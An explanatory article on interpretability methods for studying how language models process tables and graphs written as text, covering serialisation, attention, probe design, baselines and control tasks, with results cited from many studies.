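# Probing how large language models process tables and graphs

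## How a table or a graph reaches a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Its input is one long sequence, whereas a table arranges values in rows and columns, and a graph consists of points (nodes) and links between pairs of them (edges). People give models spreadsheets, database extracts and citation networks written out as text, and the models often answer questions about them correctly. To learn how they do this, researchers record the numbers that a model computes while answering. They then test whether information about rows, columns and edges can be recovered from those numbers, and whether the answer depends on that information. The usual tool for the first test is a probe, a small predictor that takes the model's internal numbers as its input, and this line of work is called probing.

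The two tests can give different results, because a model's internal numbers may identify exactly which column a value is in even when the model doesn't use that information to find its answer. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from this mismatch, and it begins with how the model receives the data.

### A table and a graph as strings

Take a table with three columns and two rows of data. In Markdown, a plain-text notation that *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) uses as its default, it looks like this:

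```
| name | age | city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 34 | Oslo |
| Ben | 52 | Rome |
```

On a screen the columns more or less line up. The model has no screen. It receives a single string, in which `\n` stands for the character that starts a new line:

```
| name | age | city |\n| --- | --- | --- |\n| Ana | 34 | Oslo |\n| Ben | 52 | Rome |
```

Serialisation turns a table or a graph into such a line. A program called a tokeniser then cuts the string into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or marks from a fixed vocabulary. Real tokenisers cut unevenly (a long surname may take four tokens), but the counts here treat every word, number, pipe, group of dashes and line break as one token. Each full line is then eight tokens long. The value 34 is two tokens from Oslo, its neighbour in the row, and eight tokens from 52, its neighbour in the column. The header "age" is 24 tokens from 52.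 In general, a row of C columns takes 2C + 2 tokens, so in a table with 64 columns a cell is 130 tokens from the one below it but still two from the one beside it.

How much damage this does depends on the shape of the table. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, wrote the same synthetic tables of 256 cells in two ways: row by row under one list of headers, and column by column with each header next to its values. The column version of the small table would be:

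```
Column name: Ana Ben
Column age: 34 52
Column city: Oslo Rome
```

Three small models (roughly three to four billion parameters) had to find the row with a given value in one column and return that row's value from another column. On tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, accuracy was 42.3 to 54.0 percentage points higher when the table was written row by row instead of column by column. On tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, writing by column was better by 35.0 to 59.0 points. The wrong answers are more informative than these accuracy gaps. When the wide tables were written row by row, one of the models (Qwen Coder) returned a value from the correct row 69.0% of the time and from the correct column 4.0% of the time, compared with 25% and 1.6% for a random pick. The pattern reversed for tall tables written column by column, where the value came from the correct column 77.0% of the time and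 from the correct row 7.0% of the time.

Column order alone did not help. In a further experiment over 16 table shapes, column order with all the headers in one list at the top scored 6.0%, against 36.4% when each header stood beside its own values. The distance between a label and its value therefore seems to matter a good deal. But Ma and colleagues identify no mechanism, and they used random strings and small models, so there is little reason to expect gaps of the same size in a much larger model. The weakness had already shown up in 2023, when *Table-GPT* deleted one cell from real tables and asked GPT-3 which column it had belonged to. GPT-3 was right 38% of the time when the missing cell's separator remained and 26% when it did not.

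Notation seems to matter less than order. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of telecommunications tables, most models did best with HTML and the Llama models with Markdown. But Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored only two points higher with HTML (85.6%) than with Markdown (83.6%), which needs 42% fewer tokens. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), finds no format that is best across datasets and models, but reports that models are vulnerable to shuffling of the table.

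The second example is a graph of four nodes in a line, a-b-c-d. *Talk like a Graph* (2023) split the task of writing a graph as text into naming the nodes and describing the edges, and Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, refined the split into node labels, computational structure (the kind of list and its order) and surface syntax. Three common structures for the path are:

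```
edge list:         (a, b), (b, c), (c, d)
adjacency list:    a: b;  b: a, c;  c: b, d;  d: c
adjacency matrix:  0 1 0 0 / 1 0 1 0 / 0 1 0 1 / 0 0 1 0
```

An edge list gives each edge once, with its two ends side by side, but scatters the mentions of each node. Here b appears twice, and its neighbours only become clear from both mentions together. Closeness in the text can also mislead. In the equally valid list (c, d), (a, b), (b, c), d and a are next to each other although they are the two ends of the path. In the matrix, the nodes have no names, only positions, and the text grows with the square of the number of nodes.

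None of these choices changes the graph. The path's three edges can be listed in 6 orders, and each edge can be written with either end first, which gives 6 × 8 = 48 different edge lists without renaming any nodes. An ideal solver would treat them all alike, but language models don't. In *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024), average accuracy on whether two nodes are connected was 89.43% when the edges came in breadth-first order (outward from a starting node, nearest first) and 78.36% when they came in random order. Some of this gap is excusable because the order affects how much work the solver has to do. As Herbst and colleagues point out, a sorted adjacency list keeps each neighbourhood in one block, whereas a shuffled edge list makes a solver search the whole list for every lookup. Renaming the nodes adds no such work, so a drop in accuracy after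 renaming is harder to excuse.

### From tokens to an answer

Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that depends only on which token it is. A stack of layers then revises the vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

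where $h_i^l$ is the activation, or hidden state, of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $f_i^l$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Because every layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model turns the final activation of the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

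Attention heads are the only part that moves information from one token to another. From each activation a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It scores every pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. With the activations stacked in a matrix $H$, the formula in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is

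$$\mathrm{Attn}(H) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose a head at the token 52 gives a score of 2 to "age", 1 to "Ben" and 0 to 52 itself, with all other scores too low to count. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds to the activation of 52 a mixture that comes mostly from "age".

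The term $M$ is the causal mask. It sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes that token's weight exactly zero. The activation at a token can therefore depend only on that token and earlier ones.

Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on a token's position, so position encoding has to supply that information. Many current models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that their score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (Vajda, 2026) points out that a language model's input is already a graph, a path from each token to the next. That path doesn't represent a table's rows and columns or the edges of a graph written out as text. A head that attends eight tokens back from 52 reaches 34, the cell above. In a table with four columns, the same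 step reaches the cell above and one to the right. No fixed distance corresponds to "same column" in every table, so a model that tracks columns across tables of different widths must use some other method, such as counting pipes or matching headers.

The mask also determines where information about structure can be. The activation at the header "age" contains nothing about 34 or 52, which come later, but the activation at 52 can depend on the header. *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard example, in which the number 12 may receive one activation under the header Age and another under Weight. In the edge list (c, d), (a, b), (b, c), the first c comes before any mention of b, so no probe could detect there that the two are neighbours. A probe might detect it at the second c, which follows b in the edge that joins them.

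### Whether the question comes before or after the table

Suppose the prompt ends with "How old is Ben?" The question follows the table, so it cannot affect any activation in the table. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves this by induction over the layers. In the first layer, the vector at each table token depends only on the token and its position. If the question doesn't change the table's vectors at one layer, it doesn't change them at the next, because each vector depends only on vectors at its own and earlier positions. The activation at 52 is therefore the same whether the user asks about Ben's age or Ana's city, and all processing specific to the question happens at the question's own tokens and after them.

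When the question comes before the table, the mask no longer prevents it from affecting the table's activations. The activation at 52 may now reflect that this is the cell the user wants. This makes a large difference to how a probe's results should be interpreted. If a probe finds column numbers in the table's activations when the question comes last, the model computes them for any table, without having seen the question. With the question first, the same probe may be picking up relevance to the question.

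The order can also affect accuracy. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a passage of text. Accuracy averaged 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the passage after the question and options. With the passage last, deleting it made almost no difference. Models without a causal mask on their input showed a gap of 0.02 points in one family of designs and 2.30 in another, which suggests that the mask is the cause. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy fell to 42.46%. The study used passages rather than tables, and the harm came from putting answer options before the evidence, so the results don't show that a question should never precede a table.

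Placing the query both before and after the data has had mixed results. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), it significantly improved looking up values in a list of key-value pairs, which is close to a table lookup, but had very little effect on answering questions from several documents. Repeating the whole prompt is meant to help for the same reason, since every token in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this doubles the memory needed for stored keys and values and quadruples the attention computation needed to process the prompt.

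### Decodable, used, reasoned with

"The model understands the table" can mean several things, and they need different evidence. The weakest claim is that the structure is decodable, meaning that a predictor given only the activation at 52 can tell that the token is in column two, and does so better than suitable baselines. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports results of this kind. It describes components of a model's activations that respond to the row index in Markdown tables and others that respond to the column index. Probes for successive indices lie along a curve much like the one the paper describes for counting characters in a line of text. This doesn't establish whether the model uses the column index when someone asks for Ben's age, because it might keep count only to predict where the next line break goes.

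A stronger claim is that the model uses the structure. Rai and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate features, the properties that activations encode, from circuits, the pathways through which a model turns features into behaviour. To test for use in the small table, one could change the activations so that they indicate column three instead of column two, then ask for Ben's age. If the model uses the column index, it should answer "Rome". Any other wrong answer would show only that the change broke something. Zhou and colleagues summarise a study of cell retrieval that makes a claim about use, namely that models locate the target cell by counting the delimiters between cells.

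An even stronger claim is that the model reasons over structure, which here means that it computes with the structure in a way that carries over to new tables, graphs and tasks. A model that finds the distance from a to d by following edges should answer three for all 48 edge lists, however the nodes are named. It should also be able to find distances in a ring or a tree, and the same computation should help it tell whether d is reachable from a.

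Herbst and colleagues studied G1, a family of models fine-tuned on graph problems, and found that performance on one task dropped when the nodes were randomly renumbered. The task was to divide the nodes into two groups with edges only between the groups. In the benchmark's data, the correct groups were always nodes 1 to x and the remaining nodes. A probe for a node's group might therefore have looked excellent on the original data simply because a node's number indicates its group. Even stable answers under renumbering would not show how the model reached them, so a claim of reasoning needs both evidence from inside the model and tests on new inputs.

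Researchers use three methods to gather evidence from inside the model. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as the column number, from the language model's activations, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Attention measurements record how much weight the attention heads put on particular tokens, for instance on "age" and "Ben" while the model produces 52. In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model during a run, for example by copying in an activation from a different run (activation patching), and compare the answers with and without the change.

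## Choosing inputs and labels

Before recording activations, researchers need a task that the model does well and that it can't do without the rows, columns or edges. A probe that identifies the column containing 52 is of little interest if the model can't give Ben's age, or could give it without the table. Researchers also need inputs in which nothing in the text besides the table or graph structure reveals the label.

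### Behaviour that depends on structure

High accuracy is not enough. Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026), in *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, asked three models whether two graphs were the same apart from the names of their nodes. On 400 pairs of different graphs, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B scored between 91.5% and 100%, whatever the prompt and format. On 400 pairs in which the second graph was a renamed copy of the first, they scored between 0% and 39.2%. A program that always answers "different" would get 100% and 0%, and Gemini came within 0.2 points of that. Anyone who probed Gemini on the first set alone would be looking for the mechanism of a comparison that the model may never make. (The study has no pairs of literally identical graphs, so it can't show that the renaming itself caused the failures. Nor did its prompts ask for written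 reasoning.)

Questions about whether a path exists between two nodes have the opposite bias. Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 answered correctly for every pair one or two edges apart in small graphs, but for only 13% of unconnected pairs. A test set full of short paths would have hidden this. They instead built a balanced set of 250 connected pairs, spread evenly over path lengths of one to five, and 250 unconnected pairs. They also used a second score that counts a "yes" as correct only when the path the model writes exists.

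A small edit serves the same purpose in the running examples. Swapping 34 and 52 in the table changes the correct answer to "How old is Ben?" to 34, although the prompt still contains the same tokens. Replacing the edge (b, c) with (b, d) reduces the distance from a to d from three to two. If the model's answers don't change to match such edits, there is no structural behaviour to explain.

Real graphs are harder to judge, because the text attached to a node may be all the model needs. Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, studied graphs of this kind, such as citation networks in which every node is a paper with its abstract. Their main model was Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which is built on Llama 2. A pretrained text encoder turned each node's description into a vector, and a trained adapter fed a sequence of these vectors to the model instead of a list of edges.

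Xu and colleagues compared three sequences. One, from an earlier system called LLaGA, lays out a node's neighbourhood as a fixed tree and adds an encoding of each position in the tree. Another is a random sample of the node's direct neighbours, without positions. The last contains only the node itself. The model had to assign the node to a class, with these accuracies (%):

| Dataset | Tree with positions | Random neighbours | Node alone |
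|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.07 | 88.56 | 85.42 |
| Citeseer | 80.31 | 80.20 | 77.74 |
| Pubmed | 92.56 | 94.80 | 94.84 |
| School | 66.43 | 82.02 | 91.13 |
| Roman Empire | 48.56 | 59.70 | 62.24 |
| Amazon Ratings | 40.97 | 41.67 | 40.38 |
| Average | 69.48 | 74.49 | 75.29 |

Linked nodes tend to share a class in the first three datasets and tend to differ in class in the other three. When the task was to predict whether two nodes are linked, random neighbours also scored higher than the tree, at 83.91% against 81.83%.

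A further experiment replaced graph neural networks, which pass information along edges, with a plain adapter network that ignores edges. The plain adapter averaged 76.26% on classification, against 67.07% to 68.24% for three graph networks, and did about as well as they did at predicting links. Some of the classification gap may come from unstable training, since one graph network's accuracy on Roman Empire had a standard deviation of 22 points across runs. On molecules, where the edges are chemical bonds, the plain adapter did about as well as the graph networks on two of three datasets. On the third, where the task is to predict whether a compound crosses the blood-brain barrier, the best graph network reached 60.29% and the plain adapter 54.57%.

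The pattern mostly held when Xu and colleagues switched to Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and when they shortened the node descriptions to titles. On two larger graphs, results with the tree and with random neighbours did not differ significantly. But these models are from 2023, and the researchers tested newer ones only in side checks, with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on two datasets and Llama 3 8B on one. The study therefore provides little evidence about current models.

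The "structure-free" prompt also retains some structure, because the edges determine which nodes can enter the random sample. On Cora and Citeseer, that sample beats the node alone by 3.1 and 2.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models treat a graph largely as an unordered set. That is a fair reading for these tasks, but it doesn't extend to questions that can only be answered from the edges, such as the distance from a to d. A probing study should therefore run the node-alone version first. If it does as well as the full graph, edges found in the activations would explain nothing about the answer, and the study needs a different task.

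### Shortcuts in tables

A table used for probing may already be in the model's training data. Bordt and Nori (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, showed that pretraining had exposed language models to many popular tabular datasets, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the same may be true of WTQ and TabFact, two standard benchmarks for answering questions and checking claims about tables. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) tests for this by having the model choose a hidden cell's value, or the one authentic row, from five options, on both the original table and altered copies. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), Silvestri and colleagues found that contamination shows up in datasets with meaningful column names or values, and that performance drops to near-random levels without those cues.

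Random cell values rule out memorised facts, but they can still reveal which column a cell is in. If the second column always holds numbers and the third always holds cities, a probe can score perfectly by telling numbers from cities. To prevent this, the values in every column should come from the same pool (random strings, for example), and the headers should change places from table to table.

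Token position is a less obvious giveaway. In the running table, under the simplified count of one token per word or mark, the values sit at these positions:

```
Ana 18    34 20    Oslo 22
Ben 26    52 28    Rome 30
```

Each line has eight tokens, so the column of a value at position $p$ is $(p \bmod 8)/2$. The value 52 is at position 28, and $28 \bmod 8 = 4$, so it is in column two. A linear probe can't easily compute remainders, but if all the tables have this shape, values occur at only six positions, and the probe only has to tell those apart. The row is even easier to find, since values up to position 24 belong to Ana and later ones to Ben.

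If Ana's name took three tokens, her age would move to position 22, where Oslo used to be, and Ben's age would move to position 30, where Rome used to be, so position would no longer determine the column. The lengths have to vary independently of the column, because if names are always long and ages always short, a probe can identify the column from length. Varying the lengths does little to separate position from row, since lower rows still come later in the text. Putting a random amount of unrelated text before the table and varying the number of columns helps, because the second row of one table can then start at the same position as the fifth row of another. A predictor given only the position, which is one of the baselines for any probe, will show whether these measures have worked.

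None of this rules out a model that counts pipe characters, nor should it, because such a model is tracking the table's structure, which the probe is meant to detect.

### Shortcuts in graphs

In the edge list (a, b), (b, c), (c, d), the nodes first appear in the order of the path, so a probe for graph distance could succeed by measuring how far apart two node names are in the text. Sorted edge lists generally have this weakness. So does the default format of the benchmark that Herbst and colleagues used, which lists edges breadth-first from node 1. Shuffling the edges and randomly swapping the two ends of each one fixes this.

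Shuffling can lower accuracy. Vajda changed only the order of the nodes in the text, and accuracy on graphs of 128 nodes ranged from 94.0% to 37.3%. It was generally highest when the relevant path appeared near the start. The behavioural check therefore has to use the shuffled inputs, since a model that did well on sorted lists may fail on them.

Even a shuffled edge list puts the two ends of every edge side by side, so the activation at b in "(a, b)" will probably carry some trace of a just because a came right before it. It is safer to add a list of the nodes in random order after the edges, such as "Nodes: c, a, d, b", and read the activations there. Each of these tokens comes after all the edges, so its activation can reflect the whole graph. In a random list of $n$ nodes, any given pair is adjacent with probability $2/n$, whether or not an edge joins it. The drawback is that nothing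 in particular requires the model to compute the graph's structure at these tokens, so if a probe finds nothing there, the information may still exist elsewhere.

The number of mentions is another cue, since an edge list mentions a node once for each of its edges. In the extreme case, a node has no edges and is never mentioned. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered correctly for about 92% to 100% of pairs that included such a node, but for only about 30% to 69% of unconnected pairs in which both nodes had edges. They suspect that models treat a node absent from the description as isolated. Unconnected pairs should therefore come mostly from separate components that each have edges. For adjacency or distance, it also helps to compare pairs of nodes with similar numbers of neighbours.

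Names can also carry meaning. Dai and colleagues took parts of WordNet, a graph of related words, and labelled the nodes either with the words or with random numbers. For connected pairs more than four edges apart in an edge list, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 65% with numbers to 92% with words. But the share of answers backed by a valid path rose only from 0% to 5%, and on pairs connected only in the opposite direction to the question, accuracy fell from 18% to 8%. With familiar words, then, GPT-4 said "connected" more often, without getting much better at finding long paths. (For directly linked nodes the words did help, with valid paths going from 64% to 97%.)

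Numbering nodes in sequence can also affect results. On small graphs given as edge lists, GPT-4 gave correct answers with valid paths 83% of the time when nodes were named 1, 2, 3 and so on, and 76% of the time when the names were random numbers. Sequential numbers can also reveal the label, as in the two-group task that Herbst and colleagues examined. Drawing new random names for each graph removes both problems. Single-token names are convenient because each mention then has exactly one activation.

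### What to predict, and at which token

How much a successful probe can show depends on the label. Each table cell has one row index and one column index, which give its position. Adjacency is a property of a pair of nodes, and for this label the balance of the classes matters. A tree of 20 nodes has 19 edges among 190 pairs, so a predictor that always outputs "not adjacent" is right 90% of the time. The test set should contain equal numbers of adjacent and non-adjacent pairs, or the score should weight the two classes equally.

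Adjacency also appears directly in the text, so a model can represent it by copying. Shortest-path distance is more demanding because a model has to combine several edges to encode, for instance, that a and d are three apart in the running example. Distance labels also need balancing, since the path has three pairs at distance one, two at distance two and one at distance three. Unconnected pairs need separate treatment because they have no finite distance.

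The correct answer is the label closest to the model's behaviour, but it reveals the least about how the model represents structure. If a probe reads 52 from the activations after "How old is Ben?", the model has found the answer, but it might have recalled it from memory rather than read it from the table. When the model answers wrongly, researchers also have to decide whether the probe should predict the correct answer or the model's answer. If a probe finds 52 while the model writes 34, this suggests that the activations contained the correct answer but the model failed to use it.

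Which token to probe depends on the label. For a cell of several tokens, the last is the natural choice, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to the rest of the value. Delimiters have an advantage over cells because every pipe starts with the same token embedding. If a probe can tell one column's pipes from another's, the difference must come from position or context, not the token itself. Researchers need to check the tokeniser first, since it may merge a pipe with a space or a line break, which could give the end of a row its own token. The last token of the prompt suits a probe for the correct answer, because the model predicts the start of its reply from there. It is a poor place to probe for the column of every cell, since most cells have nothing to do with the question.

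### Which format to use

Other comparisons of table notations have mostly found small gaps, as *TeleTables* did. *LTEM* (2026), which proposes an extended Markdown, compared six formats across five models. The new format scored 81.3%, HTML 81.2%, CSV (comma-separated values) 80.8% and LaTeX 77.7%. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about enterprise documents, HTML beat Markdown for 7 of 11 agents, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.

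Average scores can hide larger effects of format on particular kinds of questions. *TableEval* (2025) found HTML and LaTeX about two points ahead of Markdown overall, with most of the gain in questions about the table's structure. HTML roughly doubled the detection of merged cells, which it marks explicitly. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports that JSON scored slightly higher than LaTeX and Markdown overall, but did better on lookups and worse on ordered computation across rows.

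The description of a graph matters more. *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026) found that adjacency lists generally gave lower errors than edge lists in models of three to four billion parameters, though not consistently in Llama-3.2-3B. The ranking can reverse depending on the task. When models had to count edges, Herbst and colleagues saw the largest drops with adjacency lists and often sizable losses with adjacency matrices. Larger models do better, at least with syntax. The largest model they tested, gpt-oss-120B, averaged 88% in three of four notations for the same edge list. The graph-tuned G1 models varied the most.

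Dai and colleagues tested the dependence on format more directly by asking for graphs to be translated from one format to another. On graphs of 16 to 25 nodes, GPT-4 copied a list of each node's neighbours correctly every time, but produced that list correctly from an edge list only half the time. The required output was the same in both tasks, so its length can't explain the difference.

The format with the highest accuracy may be the one that leaves the model the least structure to work out. JSON typically repeats the header next to every value, as in `"age": 52`, so a probe for the column at 52 may only be picking up the word before it. An adjacency list similarly puts each node's neighbours next to it. Markdown and a shuffled edge list are better for testing whether the model works out the structure, provided that it still answers well. A second format is a useful check, because a probe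 trained on Markdown that also works on HTML can't be relying on something specific to pipes.

### Splitting by whole table or graph

A probe has to succeed on data it wasn't trained on, so it's a mistake to split individual table values at random between the training and test sets. Suppose there are 100 tables like the running example, each with six values, and 80% of the 600 values go into the training set at random. A test value's table is missing from the training set only if the table's other five values are also in the test set, which has a probability of about $0.2^5$, or 0.03%. Almost every test value therefore comes from a table that was also used in training.

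All tokens from a table, and from every reformatted or shuffled copy of it, must go to the same side of the split. Activations from one table share headers, the text before the table and the same pattern of cell lengths. A probe with thousands of inputs can learn to recognise the table and then infer a cell's column from the cells on either side, whose columns were in the training data. Such a probe would fail on a new table. For graphs, all 48 edge lists of the path must stay together. Because the independent examples are tables rather than cells, error bars should come from resampling whole tables.

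When graphs are very small, the test set will repeat structures from the training set. Ignoring node names, there are only six connected graphs with four nodes, so any sizable training set will contain them all. Larger graphs avoid this repetition, and holding out whole kinds of structure makes the test stricter. For example, one can train the probe on tables with three to six columns and test it on tables with eight, or train it on trees and test it on rings.

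## Training a probe for rows and columns

Once the tables are ready, fitting a probe is an ordinary regression or classification problem. Interpreting its score is harder, because a probe can do well for reasons unrelated to how the model represents a table.

### A score for every layer

Researchers first run the model over every table and save the activation at one token of each value, usually its last, after each layer. An activation in Qwen2.5 3B has 2,048 numbers and the model has 36 layers, so the activations for 1,000 tables with 20 values each take only about 3 GB at two bytes per number.

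The probe then maps each activation to a column number. In its simplest form it is a linear regression:

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted column. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimize the squared differences between predicted and true columns over the training tables. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the activation at 52 were (0.9, -0.4), and fitting had produced $w$ = (2, -0.5) and $b$ = 0. The prediction would be 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0, which is the correct column. A second probe predicts the row in the same way.

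The alternative is a classifier, which computes one score per column and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

If the scores at 52 are 1, 3 and 0, the probabilities are 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04, and the probe predicts column two. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct column. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) trained a probe of this kind at every layer of an eight-layer model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, with one class for each of the 64 squares. A probe for a table with eight rows and eight columns could also use 64 classes, one per cell, but separate probes for rows and columns need only 16 in total.

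A regression probe on Qwen2.5 3B has 2,049 parameters. With 600 training values, it can generally fit any set of labels exactly, including random ones. Training on more tables or penalizing large weights reduces this overfitting. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of detecting hallucinations from activations, instead reduces each activation to the $k$ directions in which the data vary most, which leaves $k + 1$ parameters to fit. Researchers should choose $k$, or the strength of the penalty, on tables used for neither training nor testing.

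The last step is to score the probe on unseen tables, repeat this for each layer and plot the results. The plot has no standard shape. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* reports that a linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the number of characters since the last line break almost perfectly after layer 1. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), probes for numerical scores written in the prompt did poorly in the first third of the layers and best in the last third. For tables, *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* (2026) measures row and column scores in Qwen3-4B. Reporting the best of 36 test scores, one per layer, overstates the result because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Choosing the layer on the third set of tables as well avoids this problem.

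### What a score means in cells

For a classifier, the usual score is accuracy, the share of test values assigned to the correct column. For a regression, it is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the same sum for a predictor that always gives the average column $\bar{y}$. A perfect probe scores 1, one that only matches this predictor scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

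R² is easy to misread because it measures error relative to the width of the table. Suppose a probe predicts 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 for the three values in Ben's row. The squared errors sum to 0.21 and the denominator is 2, so R² is 0.895. Yet every prediction rounds to the correct column. In a wide table, a higher R² can go with mostly wrong cells. If values are spread evenly over $C$ columns, the variance of the column number is $(C^2 - 1)/12$, and the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is

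$$\text{error} = \sqrt{(1 - R^2)\,\frac{C^2 - 1}{12}}$$

| Columns | Typical error at R² = 0.95 | Predictions that round to the correct column | R² needed for an error of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 columns | 89% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.64 columns | 56% | 0.988 |
| 20 | 1.29 columns | 30% | 0.997 |
| 50 | 3.23 columns | 12% | 0.9995 |

The percentages assume normally distributed errors of the same size in every column and ignore the edges of the table, where a rounded prediction is slightly more likely to be correct. At R² = 0.95, a probe usually finds the right cell in a 5-column table but usually misses it in a 20-column table.

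A probe with a nearly perfect R² may still be unable to tell neighbouring counts apart. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, for example, a regression probe for character counts from 1 to 150 had an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly, this would mean a typical error of 5.3 characters. They were not quite even, since every line has a fifth character and few have a 140th. Separate classifiers for the 150 counts had an error of 5.

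According to the same study, a high R² does not show that the model represents the count along a straight line. The average activations for the 150 counts followed a twisting curve that took six dimensions to describe well, whereas a regression probe measures only the position along one direction. The paper found similar curves for the rows and columns of Markdown tables, so it makes sense to train a classifier too, which has separate weights for each column. The components that tracked the character count responded to wider ranges at higher counts. If columns work the same way, errors will grow towards the right of a table, and an average over all columns will hide this.

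Finding a cell requires both indices. If the row and column probes are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they identify the correct cell 81% of the time.

### What the baselines rule out

The easiest check on a probe is to shuffle the column labels before training. The probe should then do no better than guessing on unseen tables, with 33% accuracy for three equally common columns and an R² of about zero or slightly less. A higher score usually means that some test tables were also in the training set. The check only detects this overlap if copies of a table have the same shuffled labels as the original.

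*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a milder shuffle, giving each sequence the complete list of labels from another. This preserves any relationship between a token's position and its label, but removes everything else that links tokens to labels. In networks trained on small formal tasks, the control probes scored about as well as predictions from position alone. On a bracket-matching task, they averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, compared with 24.23% for position alone and 100% for the real probes. The equivalent for tables is to give each table the row and column labels of another table.

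Probes need a separate baseline that uses only token position. For columns, this should be a lookup table that returns the most common column at each position in the training data, because a straight line can't capture a pattern that repeats with every row. For rows, a straight line may work well. For example, if tables have 20 rows of eight tokens each and follow 0 to 79 tokens of unrelated text, position alone predicts the row with an R² of about 0.80, or a typical error of 2.6 rows. A row probe with an R² of 0.95 only halves that error, a much smaller improvement than its score suggests.

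A probe trained on layer 0, the embeddings before the first layer, tests how well the tokens alone predict the row or column. In a model with rotary encoding, these vectors contain no information about position or context, so a probe that predicts the column from them must be using the cell values. A probe trained on the pipes instead should be exactly at chance at layer 0, unless the tokeniser has merged some pipes with neighbouring characters.

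Probing an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights helps avoid a different mistake, crediting training with something the architecture provides. Even random attention mixes earlier tokens into each activation, and the mixture contains clues to position and context. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Linear probes were right 96.6% of the time on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% of the time on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input.

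It also helps to train a probe for something that the activations cannot contain. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) did this while looking for signs that models plan rhymes in advance. At every layer of three models, its probes predicted words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text about as well as a baseline that uses only word frequencies. The causal mask allows a similar test in a table, because at the first header, "name", the model hasn't yet read how many columns there are. A probe that predicts the number of columns from that activation must be using some other clue, such as headers that occur only in wide tables.

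Some rival explanations for a probe's results can't be ruled out after the experiment. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used probes to look for a model's estimate of the hidden state of the process that generated its input. One alternative was that the model represented only its predictions for the next token. For one of the processes, the estimate and the predictions were linear functions of each other, so no linear probe could have distinguished them. The same problem arises in tables where "age" is always the second header, because a probe for column two is then also a probe for age.

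### Control tasks and selectivity

None of these baselines measures how much a probe can do by memorising. For this, Hewitt and Liang invented the control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might be a preposition throughout. Grammar is no help with such labels. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results on ELMo's first layer (%):

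| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

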